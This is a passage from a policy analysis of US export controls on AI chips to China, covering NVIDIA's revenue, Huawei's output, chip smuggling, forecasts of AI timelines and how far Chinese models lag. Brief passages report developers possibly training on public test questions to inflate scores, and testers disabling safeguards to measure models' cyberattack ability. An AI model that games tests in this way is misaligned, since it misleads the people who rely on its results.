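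The serious losses came later. When the government stopped H20 sales in April 2025, NVIDIA wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for H20 chips and parts it could no longer use. Data-centre sales to China then nearly disappeared. In the quarter to July 2026, H200 shipments to Chinese customers made up less than 1% of NVIDIA's data-centre revenue of $89.0 billion (NVIDIA, 2026), or less than $0.9 billion.

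In the quarter to October 2026, NVIDIA made a net profit of $65.3 billion and returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). That payout was more than twice what the company spent on research in the whole year to January 2025. NVIDIA can therefore pay for any research project it thinks worthwhile, with or without sales to China.

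Huang's $50 billion market also looks smaller next to NVIDIA's current sales. That is $12.5 billion a quarter, or about 11% of NVIDIA's $115.8 billion revenue in the quarter to October 2026. If the Chinese market has grown by half since he gave the figure, the share would be about 16%. NVIDIA's revenue rose by $19.6 billion in that quarter, more than either quarterly estimate of the Chinese market.

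A weaker version of the claim still holds. Companies decide how much to spend on a future chip partly by how many they expect to sell, so some projects aren't worth starting if the market is permanently smaller. This probably matters more to smaller firms. AMD expected the April 2025 restriction to cost it about $1.5 billion in sales that year, compared with total revenue of about $26 billion in 2024. But for NVIDIA, which has most of the market, the argument that Chinese sales pay for American research is weak.

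### Extra sales and diverted sales

The revenue argument also assumes that a chip sold to China is an extra sale, but that depends on supply. Suppose a chip sells for $30,000 in China and, at NVIDIA's gross margin of about 75%, costs roughly $7,500 to make. If NVIDIA has spare capacity, the sale adds about $22,500 to its gross profit. If it can't make enough chips to meet demand, and another customer would have paid $28,000 for this one, the sale adds only $2,000 and that customer goes without.

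Supply was short in late 2025. TrendForce reported that cloud capacity had sold out and that the NVIDIA chips already in data centres were fully used. A year later, NVIDIA was still growing without China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia delivers strong results as investors weigh post-Huang future* (2026) reports that the company's forecast for the quarter to January 2027 was $130 billion, above analysts' expectations, and assumed no sales of data-centre chips to China. The article also mentions soaring memory prices, a sign that at least one component remained scarce.

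The H20s of April 2025 were a clear case of extra sales. NVIDIA had already built them for Chinese customers and wrote them off because few others wanted so slow a chip. New H200s are different because TSMC makes them on much the same kind of production line as the next generation, Blackwell, and both use the same type of high-bandwidth memory. A Chinese order for H200s can therefore compete with an American order for Blackwell chips for manufacturing capacity and memory, even if no American customer wants H200s.

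That overlap should shrink as customers move to Vera Rubin, NVIDIA's newest generation, which uses a newer TSMC process. In August 2026 NVIDIA expected Vera Rubin to make up about a fifth of its data-centre revenue in the following quarter. Supply can also grow over several years. If NVIDIA could count on Chinese orders, it could book more capacity in advance, and TSMC and the memory makers could expand. The case for selling is therefore stronger for the long run than for 2026, when a chip made for China was more likely to mean one fewer for another customer.

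### Beijing and the American stack

According to Phenomenal World, Lutnick's remark about addiction so angered Chinese officials that they quickly told developers not to buy the H20. China's internet regulator banned purchases of all NVIDIA chips a few weeks later. The remark recalled the opium that Britain forced China to admit in the nineteenth century, though Chinese officials might have resisted even if Lutnick had been more tactful.

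Washington was no longer the main obstacle to H20 sales, since it had by then granted licences, but sales were only about $50 million in the quarter to October 2025, according to a summary of *NVIDIA Corporation Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call*. That was less than a thousandth of NVIDIA's $57.0 billion revenue for the quarter.

The faster H200 did little better. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University who studies Chinese military technology, reported in June 2026 that Beijing had not yet approved imports. Some shipments had gone through by late July, but NVIDIA told investors that Chinese restrictions had kept it from selling all the H200s it had licences for. NVIDIA took a $0.4 billion charge related to the chip in the first half of its financial year. Sacks had already said in December 2025 that China was rejecting American chips because it wanted to be independent in semiconductors.

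Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, argues that Beijing is getting American chips for the work where they matter most while keeping the rest of its demand for its own industry. It has told data-centre operators to get more than half of their chips from Chinese producers. Officials have told AI labs to use Chinese chips for inference, the running of finished models, but are considering allowing H200s for advanced research. Bresnick thinks that China's drive for self-sufficiency will continue anyway and that stricter controls would do little to speed it up.

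Beijing would have little reason to hold back its companies if they didn't want NVIDIA's chips. Its intervention therefore supports the premise behind selling, that developers get attached to the hardware and software they know. But it undermines the policy of selling, because the Chinese government can see that attachment forming and can stop it. The attachment is also limited. Many developers write their models in general-purpose tools such as PyTorch, which can run on several makers' chips, so a lab's few specialists can do much of the work of switching. Bresnick notes that the Chinese start-up Zhipu AI has released a model trained on domestic chips.

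The purpose of making China dependent on American chips also matters. If the aim is commercial, NVIDIA only needs to keep its Chinese customers, but leverage requires Washington to be able to threaten to cut them off. Each use of that threat gives China a reason to prepare for the next one. Washington had cut off sales three times by April 2025. A Chinese data-centre manager who remembers that would buy some Huawei chips even without an order from Beijing, and another licence from Washington would not change that. Saying on television that dependence is the goal makes it even harder to achieve.

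### Who protects Huawei's home market?

Huang is right that manufacturers improve with practice. More customers give Huawei more money and find the faults in its software, as CUDA's users did for NVIDIA over nearly two decades. An American ban pushes customers towards Huawei. But the Chinese rule on data centres gives Huawei a large part of the market even if the United States lifts every control. Huawei also makes fewer chips than China wants, so for now extra demand mostly lets it raise prices. Protection from American competition would help Huawei more once Chinese factories can produce more.

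The history of 5G fits Huang's argument badly. Washington had not barred anyone from selling 5G equipment to China, and by then no large American company was making the radio network equipment. In 2020 China Mobile, a state-owned operator, gave Huawei and its Chinese rival ZTE more than four-fifths of its main 5G contract, although European suppliers also competed for it. Huawei's government and state-owned customers protected its home market.

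Batteries are a closer match. From about 2015 Beijing subsidised only electric cars with batteries from an approved list, which left out the big Korean and Japanese makers. CATL, a young Chinese company, became the world's largest battery maker in those years. Again the protection came from Beijing, against foreign firms that were eager to sell. Advocates of selling can cite this as evidence that protected markets create strong competitors, but it gives them less reason to think that American export licences would open the market.

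Solar panels don't support the argument about a protected home market. In the 2000s Chinese panel makers exported nearly everything they made, much of it to Germany, and China bought few panels until later. The panel makers needed production equipment and customers from abroad. The solar example should therefore make a trade hawk worry more about selling China chipmaking machines than about selling it finished chips.

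Triolo would settle the dispute over chips with a sliding scale. American companies could sell China chips that are somewhat behind the best, and the limit would rise as the best chips improve. NVIDIA would stay in the market and keep some knowledge of what Chinese customers are doing. The sliding scale conflicts with Sullivan's 2022 aim of as large a lead as possible, because a fixed threshold would leave China further behind every year. An economic hawk could accept the sliding scale only if the older chips helped Chinese AI companies little.

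### Chipmaking machines

The claim that Chinese sales pay for American research is much stronger for the companies that make chipmaking machines. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA each made roughly two-fifths of their sales in China in 2024, though Chinese factories were stocking up ahead of new rules. Triolo cites a 2024 study by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which found that export controls impose significant costs on the American firms whose technology they are meant to protect. Suppliers whose Chinese customers came under US controls lost about $130 billion in combined stock-market value, and their profits and employment fell afterwards.

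Triolo adds that Chinese toolmakers won customers at home when American toolmakers had to leave, and now compete with the Americans abroad as well. His consultancy's clients have a stake in that conclusion, but he applies the protected-market argument soundly. Unlike Huawei's 5G business, this case involves customers that American companies had to give up.

The hawks' argument is also strongest for chipmaking machines. A machine works for years in a Chinese factory, and engineers learn by running it, whereas China can't copy TSMC's production process by taking an H200 apart. Selling a machine to a Chinese chip factory helps pay for research at Applied Materials, but it also raises the output of companies that want to replace NVIDIA. According to Triolo, officials did no cost-benefit analysis for the October 2022 controls, so neither side has an official estimate of which effect is larger.

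## The assumptions that separate the two cases

Jake Sullivan and Jensen Huang both want America to lead in AI, and both see China as its main competitor. Much of their disagreement over chips comes from what they expect AI to become and how long a lead in it can last. Sullivan and Tal Feldman, a law student who used to build AI systems for the US government, examine such expectations in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Foreign Affairs, January 2026). They argue that "every confident policy argument rests on hidden assumptions", and they reduce those assumptions to three yes-or-no questions.

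### Eight possible worlds

Sullivan and Feldman ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off for a long time at something "bounded and jagged", excellent at mathematics or coding but poor at judgement. They ask whether rivals can copy a breakthrough quickly, through theft, distillation or clever training on older hardware, or need chips, data and expertise that are hard to reproduce. They also ask whether China is racing to build the best models or focusing on using AI widely and imitating American advances later.

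Three questions with two possible answers each give eight possible worlds. The table shows the export control policy that Sullivan and Feldman recommend in each. Where they don't mention export controls, it gives their most closely related advice.

| AI progress | Copying | China | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Tighten controls on every layer of the chip supply chain as far as Washington can enforce them |
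| Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | None given. Protect model weights, compute and talent |
| Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Useless if China has good chips of its own, otherwise a way to buy time |
| Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | None given. Perhaps use a short lead to block others |
| Levels off | Hard | Racing | Keep controls to slow China, but don't hinder the spread of American AI abroad |
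| Levels off | Hard | Not racing | None given. Share AI with partners and keep critical parts at home |
| Levels off | Easy | Racing | Controls help less, and in extreme cases may hold back the spread of American AI |
| Levels off | Easy | Not racing | None given. Make American and allied systems the world's default |

Anthropic's argument belongs in the top row. Huang's fits best near the bottom, since he expects gradual progress and wants the world to build on American technology. A trade hawk may well expect AI to level off, but also think that China is racing and that American chips are hard to copy. Sullivan and Feldman would keep controls under those conditions too, so someone can doubt that superintelligence is coming and still support controls.

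The paper discusses export controls only in the four worlds where China is racing. This is a strange gap, because the paper also predicts that China would switch to racing "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence. Chips that a Chinese company had bought to run shopping recommendations would then be available for training. By the paper's own reasoning, there is a case for some controls even while China isn't racing.

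The three questions also affect one another. Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge that tightening or loosening export controls can make catching up harder or easier, and that Beijing will decide whether to race partly based on how hard catching up looks. An official therefore can't settle whether copying is easy before choosing a policy, because the policy affects how easy copying is. The questions don't cover when superintelligence would arrive, either. Superintelligence in 2028 and superintelligence in 2050 fall in the same row, although controls that work for five years would help only with the earlier one.

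### An illustrative calculation

Some invented numbers show how the assumptions combine. Suppose export controls cost the United States 10 units, in lost sales and friction with allies, and are worth 100 if transformative AI arrives while they still hold. If the chance of that is *p*, the balance is:

100 × *p* − 10

Someone who puts the chance at 50% gets +40 and supports the controls, while someone who puts it at 5% gets −5 and opposes them. The controls break even at 10%.

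Now suppose that Chinese labs can copy easily, so China catches up quickly whatever chips it has, and the benefit falls from 100 to 15. For someone who gives transformative AI a 50% chance, the expected net benefit is 15 × 0.5 − 10 = −2.5, so they should oppose the controls. The break-even chance rises to 67%. Two people who give transformative AI the same chance can therefore disagree about the controls because only one thinks Chinese labs can copy easily.

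The example so far gives controls no value in a world without transformative AI, but they could still have military value there. Suppose that denying chips to China's armed forces is worth 6 units in such a world. The person who gives transformative AI a 5% chance then expects 5 units from that chance and 5.7 from the military benefit (95% of 6). The balance is +0.7, so this person now narrowly favours controls.

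Here *p* is the chance that transformative AI arrives *while the controls hold*. Someone who is certain that it will come in 2045, but expects China to make all the chips it needs by 2035, should set *p* close to zero.

### Has AI progress levelled off?

The clearest attempt to argue from longer timelines to looser controls is the February 2026 Brookings commentary *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right*. It accepts much of the transformative AI case, granting that a blockade might have made sense if superintelligence had been close and had required chips that only the United States possessed. It quotes Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, for the view that officials' belief in scaling laws was the real cause of the 2022 controls. But by early 2026, the commentary argues, scaling "seems to have hit a wall", and gains were coming from useful applications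 such as coding tools. On that view, strict controls would shut American suppliers out of the top end of the world's biggest chip market for little benefit.

Even if progress had levelled off, that alone wouldn't justify loosening controls under Sullivan and Feldman's framework, which the commentator borrows. The commentator treats superintelligence and difficulty of copying as one condition, but Sullivan and Feldman treat them as two, and they still want controls if AI levels off but remains hard to copy. The argument for loosening also requires that AI be easy to copy. The commentator offers some evidence for this, including Zhipu's model built on domestic chips, and it supports loosening better than the claim about a plateau does, because progress did not plateau.

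The commentary appeared during a period of rapid AI progress. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) that coding agents had improved faster over the previous three to five months than it expected, even though it had forecast rapid progress. Its main evidence was the "time horizon" measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete at a given success rate, measured in hours of a human expert's work. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo lowered their estimate of its doubling time from five and a half months to between four and four and a half.

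Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looked at several measures together and found a clear acceleration that seemed to begin with the first reasoning models in 2024. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that most people had underestimated AI progress. Todd's own March 2025 projections for the end of 2026 were also too slow.

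The most direct test is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including results from unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies.

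The size of the speed-up is uncertain, and outsiders can't check it fully. Anthropic, which campaigns for export controls, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. But even the bottom of the range means slightly faster progress than in 2024 and 2025, not a plateau. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the underlying rate hadn't changed, but that the internal models rule this out.

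Two parts of the sceptical view are better supported. METR's evidence mostly concerns tasks with clear answers, and Epoch AI warns that work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much. So AI may still be "jagged", even if it shows no sign yet of being "bounded". METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, which fits the Brookings commentator's doubt that bigger training runs alone drive progress. Chips still matter, though, because AI that helps with research needs them to run.

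### Forecasts of when

Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that superintelligence could be three to five years away if scaling laws hold. Other forecasters' estimates vary much more widely, partly because they are predicting different things.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly polls AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. In April and May 2026 it asked them when AI would outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and it published the answers in June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, forecasts when AI will reach a lower bar, which he calls "minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence). The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*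 explains it as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. The AI Futures Project uses the highest bar in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which forecasts when AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Median AI expert, spring 2026 | Beats professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost | 2050 (25% chance by 2039) |
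| Median superforecaster, spring 2026 | The same | 2047 |
| Legg | Does the cognitive tasks that most people typically do | 50% chance by 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

The panel's dates assume that AI reaches the milestone this century, to which the median expert gives an 80% chance.

Different definitions could explain the gap between Legg and the panel, but not the gap between the panel and the AI Futures Project, which expects a harder milestone decades earlier. Part of the second gap comes from timing, because the panel answered before METR's report, which was the biggest single reason for Lifland and colleagues' revision. They inferred from the report that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the probability of a speed-up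 that large by November below 4%. Their forecast moved a long way on one heavily redacted report, so it could move back.

Recent experience still counts against the slower forecasts. The panel's median expert expected the longest time horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. Todd found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most, while AI company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. However, Todd's findings cover 18 months of mostly measurable progress and are weaker evidence about whether AI will replace lawyers or managers.

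Someone who expects AGI to be far off may also expect AI to be more than an ordinary technology. The experts on the panel gave AI, on average, a 24% chance of mattering as much as agriculture by 2040, and another 11% chance of a change comparable to the rise of humans. If controls last until 2040, the illustrative calculation using the combined 35% gives a balance of +25 if copying is hard and about −5 if it is easy.

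### Slow spread as an alternative view

The best-known argument that AI will change the world slowly is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Their argument doesn't require progress in the laboratory to stop. They count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. A normal technology can transform the economy, but only gradually, and as a tool that people control.

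Their argument separates invention, innovation and diffusion. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, gives the example of a new language model (an invention), a legal research tool built on it (an innovation) and law firms adopting the tool in large numbers (diffusion). Each step has its own delays, since someone must build the product, firms must reorganise their work around it, and regulators must decide what to allow. More compute speeds up few of these steps.

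Narayanan and Kapoor apply this to policy as well. Their 2025 essay counts export controls on hardware among the "nonproliferation" policies, which try to limit who can get powerful AI. Their follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), calls nonproliferation "brittle" because it depends on a single chokepoint. They would rather make society resilient by spreading defences against misuse across many institutions. A patched hospital network, for example, stays patched even if a rival gets round the chip controls and obtains a powerful model.

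*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor move too quickly from gradual effects to the conclusion that AI resembles earlier technologies. It argues that because AI is not normal, it is all the more important that the West keep control of its direction. The objection to Narayanan and Kapoor is fair, because slow adoption by law firms is little evidence about uses that don't require wide adoption. An AI company can use its own models for research without waiting for outside customers, and METR's report suggests that this adoption has gone quickly. An intelligence service can also use AI to look for flaws in foreign software without a whole industry adopting it. So the slow-diffusion argument is strong for the economic effects of AI but weaker for self-improvement and cyberattack, the two effects that matter most to people who want controls.

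Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who writes the ChinAI newsletter, makes the historical version of the argument in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He examines why some countries gained on others during three industrial revolutions, and finds that it depended on how widely a country spread a general-purpose technology through its economy, rather than on dominating the newest industries, which is the usual explanation. Spreading the technology required many ordinary engineers as well as a few brilliant ones.

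In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemistry, but the United States became the leading industrial economy as machine tools and mechanised production spread across its factories, helped by broad training in mechanical engineering. A century later, Japanese firms overtook American ones in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many observers expected Japan's economy to overtake America's too. It didn't, Ding argues, because American businesses adopted computers more widely and American universities trained more people to use them.

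This complicates the arguments of both the hawks and NVIDIA, because Japan's share of the chip market did not decide the outcome. It also suggests that a lead of several months in AI models matters less than how well each country uses them. In *The Diffusion Deficit in Scientific and Technological Power* (2023), Ding argues that China is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it, so Americans who judge China by its best laboratories overestimate its technological power.

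Ding's history doesn't rule out chip controls. Running AI across an economy takes chips too, so a shortage could slow the diffusion of AI in China as well as Chinese research. His evidence comes from only three revolutions that each took decades, and it concerns long-run economic growth. It can't show what would happen if AI did the work of the engineers, or if a country had a decisive military advantage for one year.

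### Choosing before the answers are known

Sullivan and Feldman advise officials to pick the world they think most likely, then check how a policy would perform in the worst ones and whether they could reverse it. For H200 sales, reversibility seems to favour waiting. Washington can refuse a licence today and grant it next year, but it can't take back a chip that is already in a Chinese data centre. Sullivan evidently prefers caution here, and called President Trump's decision to allow the sales "nuts".

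Refusing a licence can also have lasting effects. If a ban leads China to train thousands of chip engineers and build factories for them, those engineers and factories will still be there when Washington allows sales again. Huang fears this result, while Bresnick thinks China would keep building its own industry with or without a ban. Refusing a licence is the easier decision to reverse if Bresnick is right, but it may not be if Huang is.

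## What the controls have done to Chinese AI, and how each side reads it

Huang and Bresnick disagree about the effects of controls that began four years ago, in October 2022. China now has far less AI compute than the United States. Huawei's output has grown but remains a small fraction of NVIDIA's, and the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by several months. Supporters and opponents of the controls mostly accept these measurements, but they disagree about how much of the gap comes from the controls and whether it will last.

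### Shares of the world's compute

Analysts add up different chips by converting them into "H100-equivalents". The usual method, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* follows, divides a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of NVIDIA's H100. The unit doesn't account for software, where Chinese chips are weak, so it probably makes them look better than they are.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026) estimates, using customs records, that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's earlier *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) put Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025 and found that it had been falling.

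Smuggled chips could explain much of the difference, because the earlier count leaves them out. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they make up about 3% of the world's compute, which would raise China's share above 8%. Neither count includes computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### Smuggled chips

The same Epoch AI report estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The researchers estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways, first from chips leaving the legal trade and then from dealers' sales in China.

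For the first estimate, they added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Most came from two cases, the Supermicro servers and a set of chips missing from the data centres of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. They then adjusted down for false or failed cases and up for undetected smuggling. The upward adjustment is mostly guesswork. The median assumption is that investigators detect a quarter of diverted chips, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud.

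The second estimate is the number of dealers in China multiplied by the chips each might sell in a year. Reporters had found between 70 and 100 dealers, but sales per dealer could be from about 200 to 12,000 chips. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000 chips.

That agreement is reassuring, but similar results from other researchers are less so because they aren't fully independent. ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 extended an earlier one by the Center for a New American Security, and Epoch AI borrowed its dealer method from the center.

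Trade statistics offer a more independent check. According to Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. *No Red Flags*, written by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, claims a much larger total. It says that restricted NVIDIA chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China, which is very roughly 1 to 2 million H100-equivalents at the power NVIDIA's servers use.

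Their figure probably includes chips that arrived in 2026, so it doesn't necessarily contradict Epoch AI's. The customs category they use also covers ordinary servers, so they infer the presence of AI chips from the average price of $350,000 to $450,000 a unit. That price is a good clue, but it isn't enough to count the chips.

Without smuggling, China would have had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Another 660,000 from smuggling raises its compute by 55%. By the formula for the lag, that shortens the lag by about three months if training compute grows fivefold a year. Smuggling at the top of Epoch AI's range would shorten it by about six months.

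Supporters of controls see chip smuggling as a reason to enforce them. Opponents can reply that Chinese labs got the chips anyway, and that smugglers took a profit NVIDIA could have had. But smuggled servers can cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so a Chinese lab gets fewer chips for its money even when enforcement fails.

### Huawei's chips and the shortage of memory

In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, compared with NVIDIA's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also slower. In H100-equivalents the totals are 880,000 and 23 million, so Huawei would make less than 4% as much compute as NVIDIA. Bresnick's figure of less than 1% counts only Huawei's newest chip and compares it with the combined output of its American competitors.

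That newest chip, the Ascend 950, does about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, half as many as the H100 of 2022. By the US formula, its TPP is:

1,000 × 8 = 8,000

Huawei makes a chip with a total processing performance well above the American licensing threshold of 4,800, so NVIDIA needs a licence to sell China some chips that are slower than Huawei's own. People who want to sell chips to China can fairly call that threshold out of date. Supporters of controls answer that Huawei can't make enough of its chips.

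One reason is SMIC, the Chinese contract manufacturer that makes Huawei's processors. It can't buy ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines, so it prints its finest circuits in several passes on older machines. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for NVIDIA's newest chips fits about 224 million. Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect, and Huawei gave the Ascend 950 two processor dies of about 400 square millimetres each, down from about 665 in the previous model. Epoch AI thinks the aim was to lose fewer dies to defects.

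The tighter limit in 2026 is high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output this year depends on where the memory comes from:

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, from stockpiles or smuggling | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

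A third of the chips need foreign high-bandwidth memory. Chinese firms bought more than 10 million stacks before the American controls of December 2024 took effect, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out this year. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of NVIDIA's through 2028. That projection is somewhat pessimistic, because Huawei could keep making chips with slower memory, as it does now.

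The shortage also shows in the size of Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Colossus 2 must therefore hold more compute than Huawei will produce in 2026.

In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. This is at most about a fifth of what NVIDIA may make in 2028, but more than half of what the whole world had at the end of 2025. People who care about the American lead will look at the comparison with NVIDIA, but the comparison with the 2025 total is more relevant to a particular danger, such as AI that can break into power grids, because a rival needs only enough compute to reach that ability.

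### How far behind Chinese models are

Senators who discussed the gap in November 2026 put it at six to nine months. Other estimates range from four to 18 months, partly because they measure different things.

Most analysts compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones that companies run on their own servers. This roughly matches a comparison between China and the United States, because Chinese labs publish many of the strongest open-weight models and the leading American labs mostly keep theirs closed. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, from December 2026, ranks Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models, but such a ranking leaves out any Chinese model whose developer keeps the weights private.

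| Estimate | Basis | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | An index that combines many tests | 4 on average |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine tests with public questions | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Eight tests with private questions | 8–10 |
| Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* | A researcher's overall judgement | 6–18 |

Private tests probably measure the gap more accurately. Developers can train on public test questions, by accident or on purpose, which makes a model look more capable than it is. If the labs that publish open models do this more, or copy more from stronger models on similar questions, public tests will understate the gap.

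Converting scores into months adds another problem, because the result depends on how fast the leaders are improving. Epoch AI's average gap is 8 points on its index, which the leaders gain in four months at their recent pace. At half that pace, the same gap would be eight months. Two analysts who agree about how good a Chinese model is can therefore give different numbers of months.

The British and American governments' AI testing centres published a test of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot released the model. It compares what models can do instead of estimating how many months apart they are. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports the results. On 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious kind of break-in, while the most capable closed models did so on 20 of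 the 41 on average.

The gap was smaller in a simulated company network with 32 steps between the attacker and the goal. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the strongest closed models finished it in six or seven. In March, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reported that the best public models could complete just over half of a simulated attack, which is about as far as Kimi K3 got. If the two simulations are about equally hard, Kimi K3 was roughly five months behind on this task. The browser test doesn't allow a similar estimate, because a score of zero doesn't show how close a model is to its first success.

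The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary users would have seen a smaller difference. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

Opponents of controls can take Kimi K3 as proof that a Chinese lab can get close to the frontier despite them. Supporters point to how the lab might have done so. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model's release led an American agency to map the NVIDIA chips that Chinese firms legally rent abroad.

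### DeepSeek's models of early 2025

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and built R1 on top of it a month later. Its technical report on V3 gave the size of the final training run: 2,048 NVIDIA H800 chips for about 57 days, or 2.788 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour:

2,788,000 × $2 = $5.576 million

This figure left out salaries, earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips, though many people took it for the full cost of the model. The 2,048 chips were about 4% of the 50,000 that DeepSeek reportedly had.

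NVIDIA sold China the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. DeepSeek's engineers wrote low-level code to keep data moving over those links, and chose a design that uses only a small part of the model for each word.

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) finds that after the 2022 controls, Chinese research shifted, relative to other countries' research, towards methods that save compute, including compressing models and running them more efficiently. Opponents of controls see this as how good engineers respond to a shortage.

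Supporters reply that DeepSeek had nearly the best chips available, thanks to a loophole that BIS closed in October 2023. Chips work for years, so closing it would have had little effect on a model from 2024. They also cite a 2024 interview in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. DeepSeek's later attempt to train a successor, R2, on Huawei's chips also helps their case. Epoch AI reports that the company went back to NVIDIA after Huawei's own engineers couldn't get a training run to finish.

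The supporters have the stronger argument here. V3 shows that engineers can work around slow links, and the controls may well have made them look harder for ways to do it. But DeepSeek had plenty of good chips, so V3 is little evidence of what a country without them could do.

### GLM-5 on Huawei chips

GLM-5, which Zhipu AI released in February 2026, is a harder case for supporters of the controls. BIS had put Zhipu on the Entity List a year earlier, so the company could no longer legally buy NVIDIA chips. It reportedly trained GLM-5 on Huawei chips instead.

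Training is harder than inference because thousands of chips must work together for weeks, and a fault in one can delay the rest. DeepSeek had failed at training on Huawei's chips, so a success only months later suggests that Huawei's software had improved.

Opponents of controls see the start of a Chinese version of Nvidia's CUDA software, as customers who have no choice but to use it find the bugs. Epoch AI describes this as a real possibility, though still in its early stages. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are starting to train them. Meituan, a food delivery company, goes further and says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that is technically plausible.

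Supporters can accept all this and still point to how few chips China has. A training run the size of DeepSeek's V3 would occupy about 0.2% of Huawei's 2026 compute output for two months. China can therefore train quite a few good models on its own chips, but it doesn't have enough to run thousands of experiments, train much larger models and serve hundreds of millions of users at the same time.

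GLM-5 shows that a lab can train a strong model without NVIDIA's chips. It doesn't show how many chips, failed runs or answers copied from other models went into it. It also doesn't show that Chinese labs prefer Huawei's chips, since Epoch AI finds that they still use NVIDIA's hardware when they can get it.

### China without the controls

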